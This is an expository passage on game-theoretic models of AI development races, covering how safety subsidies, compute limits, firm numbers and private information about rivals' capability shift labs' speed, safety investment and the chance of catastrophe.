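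Under a log-convex curve, the sign of the reply's slope depends on the size of the cost. In an example with the curve (1 + X)⁻³, a unit of speed earns 1 if disaster is impossible. Without a cost, both developers choose a speed of 1 and the slope is +1/2. A cost of 1/32 per unit of speed, about 3 percent of those earnings, slows both to 0.5 and reduces the slope to zero. At a cost of 0.1, both choose 0.31 and the slope is −0.19. If developers paid the cost only when no disaster happened, it would stay inside the bracket with their gains and the original rule would apply.

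The guarantee about total speed is more robust, because it holds for any cost function in which each extra unit of speed adds at least as much cost as the one before. The export-control example in which total speed rose breaks this condition. There, a(6 − a/4 − b) equals a(6 − X) + 3a²/4, and the last term acts like a cost that falls ever faster as A speeds up.

The cross-derivative formula uses only best replies, so it is more precise than a test at every pair of speeds. In *Ordinal versus cardinal complementarity*, Amir gives a counterexample in which neither increasing differences nor the ordinal condition needs to hold everywhere. He also derives exact conditions for falling replies by testing only the outputs that a firm would choose.

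### Discounting, shared hazard and the contest for a prize

In Gan's model, the shared danger makes labs go too fast because each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the others, but it doesn't make labs respond to each other. Gan measures how much of the race comes from ignoring this harm and how much comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up research. Each month that a powerful model is in use carries some danger, and so does training the next one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers.

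A lab accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rates over the period, by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For N labs alike, it is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

The first part is the monthly discount rate r, since delay postpones the lab's gains. The second arises because a lab counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds. The third is the contest, in which κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value that the surviving labs would hold.

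Gan takes an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. There are three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month, and Gan sets π at one half and chooses κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month, with 0.25 coming from discounting, 0.50 from the shared hazard and 7.5 from the contest.

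| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the same share for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and extends the takeoff period to 69 months. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the labs spend 7.7 percent on research and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

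Removing the contest from the race first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all of its hazard, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if all its private gains from speed, including those from the contest, were three times as large. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average falls to 44 percent, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

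Gan's fitting method largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. At 50 percent research, another month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Discounting and shared hazard explain only 0.75 of those points, and the method attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry because they underestimate the danger, the method would attribute their haste to the prize. When the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and shared hazard alone push labs past 50 percent research, so no contest is needed to explain that level.

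Gan proves that, whatever the calibration, the hurdle rises with the number of labs if each lab's share of the hazard shrinks in proportion. In the calibration, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs and 10.6 percent for four. A higher hurdle means more research only if the value of delay rises with research, which Gan assumes. With two labs, research takes 11 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent.

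The value of delay is the benefit of more safety knowledge minus the harm of longer exposure. At the baseline, a month of delay cuts cumulative hazard by 10.8 points through added safety knowledge but adds 2.6 points of exposure. If the takeoff takes nine months at full speed, the same total danger is concentrated in half the time, so exposure rises to 6.4 points a month and delay becomes less valuable.

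If labs published all their capability findings immediately, this would remove both the contest and the neglected hazard. All labs would share one frontier, so none could get ahead, and each lab's research would change the common risk and the common arrival date in the same proportion. Labs would then choose the same total research as under the common rule. Gan notes that, in practice, releases come late, leave some work private and also reach foreign rivals.

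Each lab in the model chooses one research share for the whole period and can't react to news about who is ahead. The labs' payoffs leave out customer revenue and the losses of everyone outside the industry, so even the common rule is not a social optimum. Gan checked the equilibria numerically but did not prove that they are the only ones.

### Two states that can race or pause

When developers choose between two actions, the cost of disaster can have an effect with a sure sign even when the gap between the developers does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) shows this in a model of two states, a leader and a laggard. A state that races and wins causes a disaster with a probability of 15 percent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins never causes one. A disaster costs each state C, where a safe win is worth 1.

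If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its capability lead and σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. If one state races while the other pauses, the gap shifts by 0.15 in the racer's favour. Let q be the chance that a state's rival wins when both make the same choice. If losing safely is worth nothing and σ is 0.1, a state pauses against a pausing rival when C is at least 5.18q − 1, and against a racing rival when C is at least 19.7q − 1.

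The cost of disaster, C, must be higher for a state to pause when its rival races than when its rival pauses, so the two states' decisions to race are strategic complements. The paper's general formulas imply the same for all parameters that give a state any reason to race. A higher C also makes pausing more attractive to each state, whatever the other does. So as C rises, the equilibria with the most and the least racing either stay the same or move towards pausing.

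A larger capability gap has no such sign, because it lowers q for the leader and raises it for the laggard. These are the values of C that lead to each outcome:

| Capability gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 | Never |
| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Below 3.9 |
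| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 | Above 3.9 |

At a cost of 2, equal states might both pause if they trusted each other. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard races no matter what the leader does, so both race. With a gap of 0.2, only the leader pauses. The leader's chance of winning drops from 88 to 62 percent, but the chance of disaster falls from 15 to under 6 percent, because disaster is now possible only if the laggard wins.

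A smaller advantage for the winner makes both states more willing to pause. More luck has mixed effects. The paper reports that it widens the range in which pausing is rational, and this is true for equal states, which are both sure to pause once C exceeds 2.2, rather than 8.9, when σ doubles. However, a leader that is 0.3 ahead would pause at any value of C when σ is 0.1, but when σ is 0.2 it races if the laggard races and C is below about 0.15.

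The model understates how much a state would give up in a real moratorium. A state that pauses can still win without any danger, and its payoff is no lower if the prize comes later. The states also choose only once, so neither can pause first and resume if the other races.

The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023 as evidence that governments' perceived C is rising. These show growing concern, but a sure mutual pause in the table requires governments to believe that losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Polls about whether people are worried don't measure that ratio.

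## A developer divides its compute between capability and safety

The two states in the last model could only race or pause. A developer also decides how much of its computing power, or compute, to use for making its systems safe. A policy aimed at safety work usually changes capability work too.

### When safety work makes speed more profitable

Let x be the compute a developer spends on capability and s the compute it spends on safety. The two are complements in its payoff if more of one raises the marginal gain from the other. Safety work can make a stronger product easier to sell. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Capability can also make safety work more productive, for instance when stronger models help researchers find flaws. Safety also makes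 speed less dangerous for the developer itself, which is why the racing labs in Gan's model sped up when they had to do more safety work.

If the payoff is supermodular, Topkis's theorem implies that a subsidy for safety never lowers either activity. Suppose the payoff is

4x + 4s − x² − s² + xs.

Without the subsidy, the developer chooses 4 units each of capability (x) and safety (s). A subsidy of 3 per unit of safety raises s to 6. The extra safety makes capability more profitable, so x rises to 5. The subsidy therefore raises risk if a unit of capability adds more than twice as much risk as a unit of safety removes. If c·xs replaces the term xs, capability rises by c/2 for each extra unit of safety. If c is negative, the two activities are substitutes, and the subsidy is certain to lower risk.

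Safety advocates often argue that safety is good for business. If that is because safety lets a company sell stronger systems, a safety subsidy can also lead the company to put more compute into capability, which should concern those advocates.

### A fixed stock of chips

In that example the developer could buy as much compute as it wanted. Over a few months its supply of chips is roughly fixed, so its plans must satisfy x + s ≤ K. Like the earlier cap on months plus teams, this limit rules out some joins. For example, it allows (K, 0) and (0, K) but not their join, (K, K). The feasible plans are therefore not a sublattice, and the theorems of Topkis and of Milgrom and Shannon don't apply.

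If the developer uses all its chips, choosing s also determines x = K − s, so it has only one choice to make. A safety subsidy of τ per unit adds τs to the payoff, so the payoff has increasing differences in s and τ whatever its other terms are. Raising the subsidy therefore never reduces safety or increases capability, even when the two are complements. With K = 8 in the example, the subsidy of 3 moves the developer from 4 units of each to 4.5 of safety and 3.5 of capability. This means the same subsidy can lower risk this year and raise it later, once the developer has ordered more chips.

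The effect of a growing stock of chips is harder to analyse. A developer with more chips may do less safety work, even when safety and capability are complements. Suppose it puts s chips into safety and x into capability, and its payoff is 6s + x². Neither activity affects the marginal gain from the other, so the payoff is (weakly) supermodular. With 5 chips, the developer earns 30 from safety alone and 25 from capability alone, so it puts all 5 into safety. With 7 chips, it would earn 42 from safety alone and 49 from capability alone, so it puts all 7 into capability and does no safety work.

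Quah's *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* generalizes the strong set order so that it can compare budgets. The strong set order compares two plans with their meet and join, and the four points form a rectangle. The generalized order uses a parallelogram instead, so that all four corners can fit within the two budgets, but it requires a stronger condition on the payoff. Safety rises with the stock if the payoff is supermodular and, with safety held fixed, concave in capability. Capability rises if the payoff is supermodular and concave in safety.

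The proof is short. Suppose (x′, s′) is best with the small stock and (x″, s″) is best with the large one, yet s″ is smaller than s′ by δ. With the small stock, the developer could have moved δ chips from safety to capability. It didn't, so

f(x′, s′) ≥ f(x′ + δ, s″).

With the large stock, it can move δ chips the other way and reach (x″ − δ, s′). Since x″ − δ is larger than x′, supermodularity makes the added safety worth at least as much as it was with the small stock. Concavity makes the capability given up worth no more. So

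f(x″ − δ, s′) ≥ f(x″, s″),

and a plan with the old level of safety is also among the best with the large stock. With unique best plans, safety can't fall at all.

When chips have more than two uses, Quah's condition for safety is concavity in every direction that raises some of the other uses and leaves safety unchanged. The result also holds when costs aren't a plain sum, provided the cost function is submodular (the reverse of supermodular) and has the matching convexity.

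The effect of more chips on safety compute depends on whether capability has diminishing returns, and in a race it may not. If a lab needs a cluster of some minimum size to train the next generation of models, more chips could put that training within reach and lead the lab to move compute away from safety.

### Cheaper compute can buy more safety work and less safety

Even when both uses grow, the system may end up less safe, because stronger systems may be harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues build this into a race in which each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. If X_p and X_s are the amounts for each, then performance p and safety s are

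p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s stands for odds, so the developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises; if θ is negative, safety becomes easier instead. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A safe win is worth 1, and each developer loses d if there is a disaster. In the base case, each developer may cause a disaster independently of the others.

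Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = A·B^(−θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so they improve when α > θβ and worsen when α < θβ. Jensen and colleagues find that the equilibrium follows the same rule. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β.

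To see the size of the effect, take two developers with α = β = d = 1/2, and in each case choose A so that the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent.

| θ | Chance of disaster | After the price of compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 21.1% |

Jensen and colleagues established their claims by solving the model at many parameter values, and they say plainly that this is not proof. For identical developers with independent risks, though, the first-order conditions go most of the way. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, each of n developers chooses

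rX_s = ασ(1/n + d)/(1 + s),

rX_p = βσ[(n − 1)/n² − θ(1/n + d)/(1 + s)].

For a given s, the price r only scales both amounts up or down together. Substituting these amounts into the formula for s leaves r in a single factor, r^(θβ − α). If θ is nonnegative and α is at most 1/n, the resulting equation has one solution for s, and s rises with r exactly when θβ > α.

The sign therefore depends on the assumption of power functions, which give α, β and θ the same values at every scale. If the difficulty of safety grows faster at higher levels of performance, cheap compute could help safety at first and then harm it. Jensen and colleagues can cite many experiments in which performance follows a power law in compute. For safety, they cite two papers with results on some benchmarks and acknowledge that there is far less research. A government that wants to tax or subsidise compute for safety's sake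 therefore needs to know θ, an exponent for which there is little evidence.

### Subsidising the more careful developer

A funder that can't slow the whole race may want to help the developer it trusts most, perhaps with cheap compute. In this model, as a subsidy brings any one developer's price of compute towards zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 1, provided d is positive. The developer's rivals can't compete, so it no longer has to concentrate on performance and can spend its compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable in itself, the subsidised developer would still have some reason to improve performance.

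Moderate subsidies reduce risk less reliably. When θ isn't too low, a small subsidy to one developer first reduces safety, and risk falls only as the subsidy grows. The definition of "careful" also matters.

In one version, a careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster, so its d is higher. If risks are independent and θ is low, subsidising this developer is worse for safety than giving its less careful rival the same subsidy. The rival responds by cutting safety to stay competitive, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for it. Subsidising the rival instead eases the pressure on the developer more inclined to cut safety, and the careful developer won't give up as much safety to keep up. In one example, where the careful developer's d is twice its rival's and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the rival is the better recipient at every θ plotted. If safety is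 made ten times as productive and performance half as productive, the careful developer becomes the better recipient at high θ.

In the other version, the careful developer is the one that believes safety is hard, meaning that A is low. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart, it is always better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard. When the beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can do harm. When risks are independent, even a large gap in beliefs doesn't guarantee the result.

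Developers can also differ in how well they turn compute into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the other whenever θ is above −1. With independent risks, this holds only when θ is high enough. At the highest values of θ in the paper's example, subsidising neither developer is safer than subsidising either one.

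These patterns are numerical and don't establish which recipients are better to fund. A funder would need to know how risks combine and how strongly safety and performance conflict before it could tell whether a medium-sized grant to the "good" lab helps.

### More firms on the same resources

Jensen and colleagues assume two developers for most of their results, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the chance of doom once AGI arrives.

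A small model with the same trade-off shows how this can happen. Each firm has R units of resources and puts a share y into speed. It reaches AGI at a hazard rate of yR, and if it gets there first, the chance of doom is also y. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. Doom costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at a rate of 1. Firm i's payoff is then

[yᵢ(1 − 2yᵢ) − Σyⱼ²] / (1/R + yᵢ + Σyⱼ),

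where the sums run over its rivals. Here is what happens when firms divide a pool of 6 units equally.

| Firms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Chance of doom when AGI arrives | 16.7% | 22.7% | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| Average value of AGI's arrival to a firm | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.15 |

A firm that shifts resources to speed gains some of its rivals' chance of winning, and it can gain more when it has more rivals. It also considers only its own loss from doom.

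The last row falls below zero once there are more than three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind, above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. One of them, Wioletta Dziuda, explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the small model with six firms, each expects −0.095 from racing, −0.158 from putting nothing into speed while the others keep racing, and zero if nobody races.

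### Why extra resources help a few firms and harm many

In both the small model and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of more resources per firm on the chance of doom also changes sign at the critical size.

| Chance of doom | 1 unit per firm | 4 units per firm | 10 units per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 23.9% | 22.4% | 21.4% |
| Three firms | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
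| Five firms | 26.7% | 27.8% | 28.2% |

Speed raises a firm's chance of winning, raises the chance of doom, and ends the race sooner. With more resources the race is short anyway, so the last effect matters less. When there are two firms, AGI is on average good for each of them, and their impatience to get it is a reason to favour speed. Extra resources weaken that reason, so the firms become more careful. With five firms, AGI is on average bad for each, which gives them a reason to delay it. Extra resources weaken this reason for delay, so the firms become less careful.

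If a safe win is worth V and doom is a loss of D, the critical size in the small model is 2 + V/D. It is smaller when firms fear doom more, although for any given number of firms, greater fear makes them safer.

The exact match between the two cutoffs rests on the assumption that danger depends on the share of resources that goes to speed. If danger depended on the absolute amount of safety work, extra resources would increase safety directly. They would still lower the chance of doom at the critical size and somewhat above it, so the sign of their effect would change at a larger size, or never.

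### Consolidation, commitments and a careful public project

Limits on computing power are a common proposal, but on this account they could backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda, as quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order is important. In the small model, merging six firms with 1 unit each into two with 3 units each lowers the chance of doom from 27.4 to 22.7 percent, and then raising each merged firm's resources to 10 units lowers it to 21.4 percent. Raising all six firms' resources to 10 units without any mergers would increase it to 29.1 percent.

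Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. A real merger would also cause the usual harms of market power.

They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors slow down as well. In the small model, a firm's best share of compute for speed is (1 − U)/4, where U is its payoff, so a firm with better prospects puts less into speed, much as in Lee and Wilde's race. Suppose two firms have 3 units of compute each, and one commits to a share of 20 percent instead of 22.7 percent. The other lowers its share to 22.2 percent, and the chance of doom falls to 21.2 percent. The committed firm's payoff rises by about 1.5 percent and its rival's by 20 percent. Committing to a share of 15 percent would leave the firm worse off than making no commitment.

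The third idea is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School, it could also encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the small model, this happens only when there are many firms. When a project that reaches AGI at a hazard rate of 0.5 and never causes doom joins six firms, each firm cuts the share of its compute that goes to speed from 27.4 to 26.9 percent. With two firms, each raises its share from 22.7 to 23.2 percent, because the project might take a prize they expect to enjoy. The overall chance of doom falls in both cases, since the project may win, but the project doesn't reliably make private firms more cautious.

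### A model in which two firms are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three coauthors, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if the loosest choice exceeds an unknown threshold. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival weakens itself without reducing the risk, so all players choose the same level in every equilibrium without randomising. That level depends on the player that most wants to win.

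Let a catastrophe cost 1 and let that player value winning at π. With N players, a level x can be an equilibrium below the maximum only if

α·(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ x·F′(x)/(1 − F(x)).

F(x) is the chance of a catastrophe at level x, and α measures how decisive strength is. The left side is the pressure to loosen restrictions. As the number of players grows, a small gain in strength becomes less likely to decide the winner, so the pressure eventually falls. If α is 1 and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is as follows.

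| Players | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth half of what a catastrophe costs | 9.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Winning is worth five times as much | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.6% | 23.1% |

Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case when the prize is relatively small, which by the formula means smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. When the prize is larger than that loss, adding a third competitor makes the outcome worse, and adding more after that improves it.

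In the small model of the AGI race, a firm that becomes more reckless raises the danger only if it wins, which happens less often as more firms join. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player always sets the danger for everyone, so the harm from recklessness hardly shrinks as the number of players grows. Whether a regulator should prefer two labs or ten therefore depends on whether the danger comes only from the winner or from any lab that is too reckless, and the effect of adding labs has no sure sign until that is settled.

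### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

A developer also uses compute to serve customers, so it can do more safety work without doing less capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab and compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from serving customers. The model uses the same takeoff period as Gan's model of racing labs. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers.

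If the extra safety compute comes from serving customers, the developer reaches each level of capability on the same date as before but with more safety knowledge. Danger then falls, whatever the exact functions, as long as safety compute adds knowledge and knowledge reduces danger. If the compute comes from capability research, progress also slows. As in the racing model, longer exposure can outweigh the extra time for learning, so slowing research could by itself raise or lower danger.

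In Gan's calibration, slowing research helps, and a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But taking compute from research also delays the finished system and whatever it would bring customers. Gan compares the two sources of safety compute by the hazard each removes per unit of customer services lost.

| After the takeoff period | Taken from customers | Taken from research |
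|---|---|---|
| Freed research compute can serve customers at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of it can | less than 0.111 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff. Above it, taking compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from research. The break-even point rises with the sacrifice that a regulator is willing to ask of customers, because each further unit taken from them causes a larger loss. When customers may lose up to 34.5 percent of their services during the takeoff, the break-even point passes 100 percent, so taking compute from research always causes the smaller loss.

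In the main case they may lose 11.5 percent. A constant rule can then raise the safety share from 5 to 14.77 percent without changing research. If the lab does more of the safety work early, when the knowledge protects more of what follows, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance, it falls to 14 percent. Allowing cuts to research as well would improve on this by less than one percentage point.

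These numbers depend on assumptions that use square roots. Gan assumes that half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so nearly tripling that share speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. Gan also models the value of customer services as a square root, which is why the loss from taking more compute from customers grows so quickly. The threshold moves when Gan varies these assumptions.

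The calculation also assumes that safety work does not advance capability. If it does, safety compute makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, so the earlier complementarity returns in a different form. Gan finds that a developer loses more by committing to fixed shares in advance when this spillover is uncertain than when the effectiveness of safety research is uncertain.

### Safety that the market pays for

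Companies also invest in safety because accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies errors such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophes. In its setup, one provider trains a model, and m competing firms build products on it. The provider and the firms can all pay for extra safety training, but only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

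A firm's accident costs grow with its sales, so safety and output are complements. If the provider supplies n units of safety data, each firm adds

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is the size of the accident costs that training can remove, and β is how fast training removes them. A measures how much a firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of data, and ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's task. As with shared safety research, the provider's work crowds out the firms'. The sum k + n^ρ never falls when the provider does more, so a minimum standard for the provider can't reduce it as long as nobody leaves the market.

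Competition gives each firm a stronger incentive to have lower costs than its rivals, but it also reduces each firm's sales and therefore its accidents. If the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, going from two firms to five lowers k_m by about 17 percent. The provider has a reason to do more because its work now serves five customers. Total safety training therefore tends to fall as the first few competitors enter and to rise once there are many.

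Five firms with very similar products (0.8 on the same scale) would still choose a k_m nearly twice as high as the level that maximises industry profit, because each wants safer products partly to take sales from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it must bargain for its fees and captures only part of what its safety work is worth.

Fines for accidents raise b and so raise total safety training. While the firms do some of their own training, a subsidy to them raises the total, but a small subsidy to the provider only shifts training from the firms to the provider. Once the provider does all the training, a subsidy to the provider raises the total, and a small one to the firms does not.

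Tsoy derives all this from a linear approximation in which accident costs are small. Under this approximation, a firm's safety training doesn't depend on its rivals'. In the full model, a rival with safer products and lower costs would take some of the firm's sales. The firm would then have fewer accidents to prevent, so safety efforts would be strategic substitutes among firms that sell similar products.

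## Developers who do not know how capable their rivals are

Developers usually know their own progress better than their rivals'. Economists model this as a Bayesian game. Each player learns its own type, here its capability, but knows only how likely each of its rivals' possible types is. A strategy assigns an action to every type the player could be. In equilibrium, each type's action does best on average against the rivals' strategies. A strategy is monotone if the action never falls as the type rises, or if it never rises as the type rises.

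### When more capable developers do more

If a developer can go slowly, at medium speed or fast, a monotone strategy consists of two cut-offs. The developer goes slowly if its capability is below the first, fast if it is above the second, and at medium speed in between.

In 2001, Susan Athey proved the existence of an equilibrium in which every player uses a monotone strategy and nobody randomises. The main condition is that each player's expected payoff has single crossing in its own action and type whenever its rivals use monotone strategies. Each player then has a monotone best reply, and a fixed-point theorem shows that there is a set of cut-offs that are mutual best replies. Rivals' actions don't have to be strategic complements.

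Athey's theorem covers a single action and a one-dimensional type. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, describe later extensions. In 2003, David McAdams allowed several actions and multidimensional types, so a developer could choose both testing and monitoring, and know both its talent and its computing power. The expected payoff must then also be quasisupermodular in the actions. Philip Reny's 2011 paper, *On the existence of monotone pure strategy equilibria in Bayesian games*, covers more general actions and types. It weakens both this condition and Athey's single-crossing condition, and it lets the modeller choose an order of types to suit the problem. For example, one auction with risk-averse bidders has no monotone equilibrium under the usual order but has one under an order that Reny constructed.

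A monotone equilibrium can still be implausible. In an auction described by He and colleagues, one bidder values the item at 5 or less and the other at 7 or more. In one equilibrium, the first always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. The first bidder bids 5 even when the item is worth nothing to it, and pays nothing only because it is sure to lose. They also construct a game that meets the conditions of all three theorems, yet in every monotone equilibrium some player uses a weakly dominated action. Requiring increasing differences and supermodularity, instead of their ordinal counterparts, guarantees a monotone equilibrium without this flaw.

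### Averaging over possible rivals

Athey's condition applies to an expected payoff, which may not satisfy single crossing because it is a sum. The same problem arises in working out how a developer responds to a rival's slowdown.

Suppose developer B can be careful, with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, or hasty, with a 50 percent chance. A safe win is worth 100, and any other outcome is worth nothing. B's rival, A, may be weak or strong. Against a weak A, a careful B wins 75 percent of the time if A is fast and 90 percent if A is slow, while a hasty B wins 90 percent if A is fast and 96 percent if A is slow. Against a strong A, a careful B wins 5 percent of the time if A is fast and 30 percent if A is slow, while a hasty B wins 10 percent if A is fast and 60 percent if A is slow.

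| B's expected payoff | Weak A, fast | Weak A, slow | Strong A, fast | Strong A, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 72 | 4 | 24 |
| Hasty | 45 | 48 | 5 | 30 |
| Gain from care | 15 | 24 | −1 | −6 |

B is careful if it knows that A is weak and hasty if it knows that A is strong, whether or not A slows down. But suppose B thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A is strong. B's average gain from care is then 0.6 when A is fast and −3 when A is slow, so A's slowdown makes B switch from care to haste. When a strong A goes fast, B has little chance against it and does better to concentrate on beating a weak A safely. When A slows down, B has a better chance of beating even a strong A, which makes haste worthwhile.

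Signed-ratio monotonicity, the condition Quah and Strulovici found for sums to keep single crossing, rules out such reversals. Let f(t) and g(t) be two gains that each have single crossing in t. Every weighted sum with non-negative weights has single crossing if and only if the ratio −g/f never rises with t wherever g is negative and f is positive, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. The proof uses weights that make the sum zero at one t. If the ratio is larger at a higher t, the negative part outweighs the positive part there and the sum is negative.

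In the example, A's slowdown raises the ratio from 1/15 to 6/24, so the condition fails. If B's loss from care against a slow, strong A were 1.5 instead of 6, the ratio would fall to 1/16, and A's slowdown could not make B hasty, whatever the odds.

If a single rival could be any of more than two types, it is enough for every pair of gains to meet the condition. When there are several rivals, each with its own type, Quah and Strulovici need the condition only for pairs in which every rival's type is at least as high in one combination as in the other, but they also require a similar condition on how the gain varies with the rivals' types. Their result still holds if a developer's own capability tells it something about its rivals' capabilities, as it would if a discovery that helped one lab had probably helped the others too.

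### The same strategies with opposite replies

A monotone strategy describes how a developer's action varies with its own type, but it doesn't determine how the equilibrium moves when a policy or a rival's behaviour changes.

To see this, we can add private information to the two earlier speed games. In the substitutes game, let A's payoff be θa − a² − ab, where a is A's speed, b is B's speed and θ is A's capability, which is 10 or 14 with equal probability. In the complements game, let A's payoff be 32 + θa − a² + ab − 8b, where θ is 2 or 6, again with equal probability. B's payoffs and odds are the same with the roles swapped. In both games, the less capable type chooses a speed of 3 and the more capable type chooses 5.

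| Speeds of the less and more capable types of B | Substitutes game | Complements game |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Each developer thinks its rival is the more capable type with 75% probability | 2.83 and 4.83 | 3.5 and 5.5 |
| A commits to a speed of 2 | 4 and 6 | 2 and 4 |

Athey's theorem applies to both games because capability raises the marginal gain from speed in each. Predicting a policy's effect requires a condition on how the players affect each other. In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (2007), Vives and Van Zandt assume that rivals' actions are complements and that a player's payoff has increasing differences in its own action and everyone's types. They also assume that a higher type never makes a player expect lower types among its rivals. Under these assumptions, the game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, both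 in monotone strategies.

Vives and Vravosinos report that both equilibria rise when players come to expect their rivals to have higher types, even if the players start with different beliefs. News that rivals are more capable therefore speeds up every type or leaves its speed unchanged, as in the complements game. Averaging preserves increasing differences, so the earlier results on policies that raise the marginal gain from speed also hold here.

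### A race in which each developer knows its own capability

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, its safety level. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0. In the version solved earlier, developers did not know even their own capability. Now suppose each of n developers knows its own capability, but knows only that its rivals' capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and µ.

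A developer with capability x that aims for a score of k has a safety level of x − k. If its chance of winning at that score is P(k), winning contributes P(k)(x − k) to its payoff, and its payoff if it loses doesn't depend on x. The same increase in the chance of winning is therefore worth more to a more capable developer. The payoff has increasing differences in score and capability whatever the rivals do, so more capable developers choose higher scores.

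In a symmetric equilibrium, the most capable developer wins, so a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose it cuts its safety by a small amount ε. If it would have won anyway, this only adds danger, which costs it ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. But the cut also lets it overtake rivals that are slightly more capable. Scores rise by 1 − s′(x) per unit of capability, so its chance of winning goes up by

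ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹].

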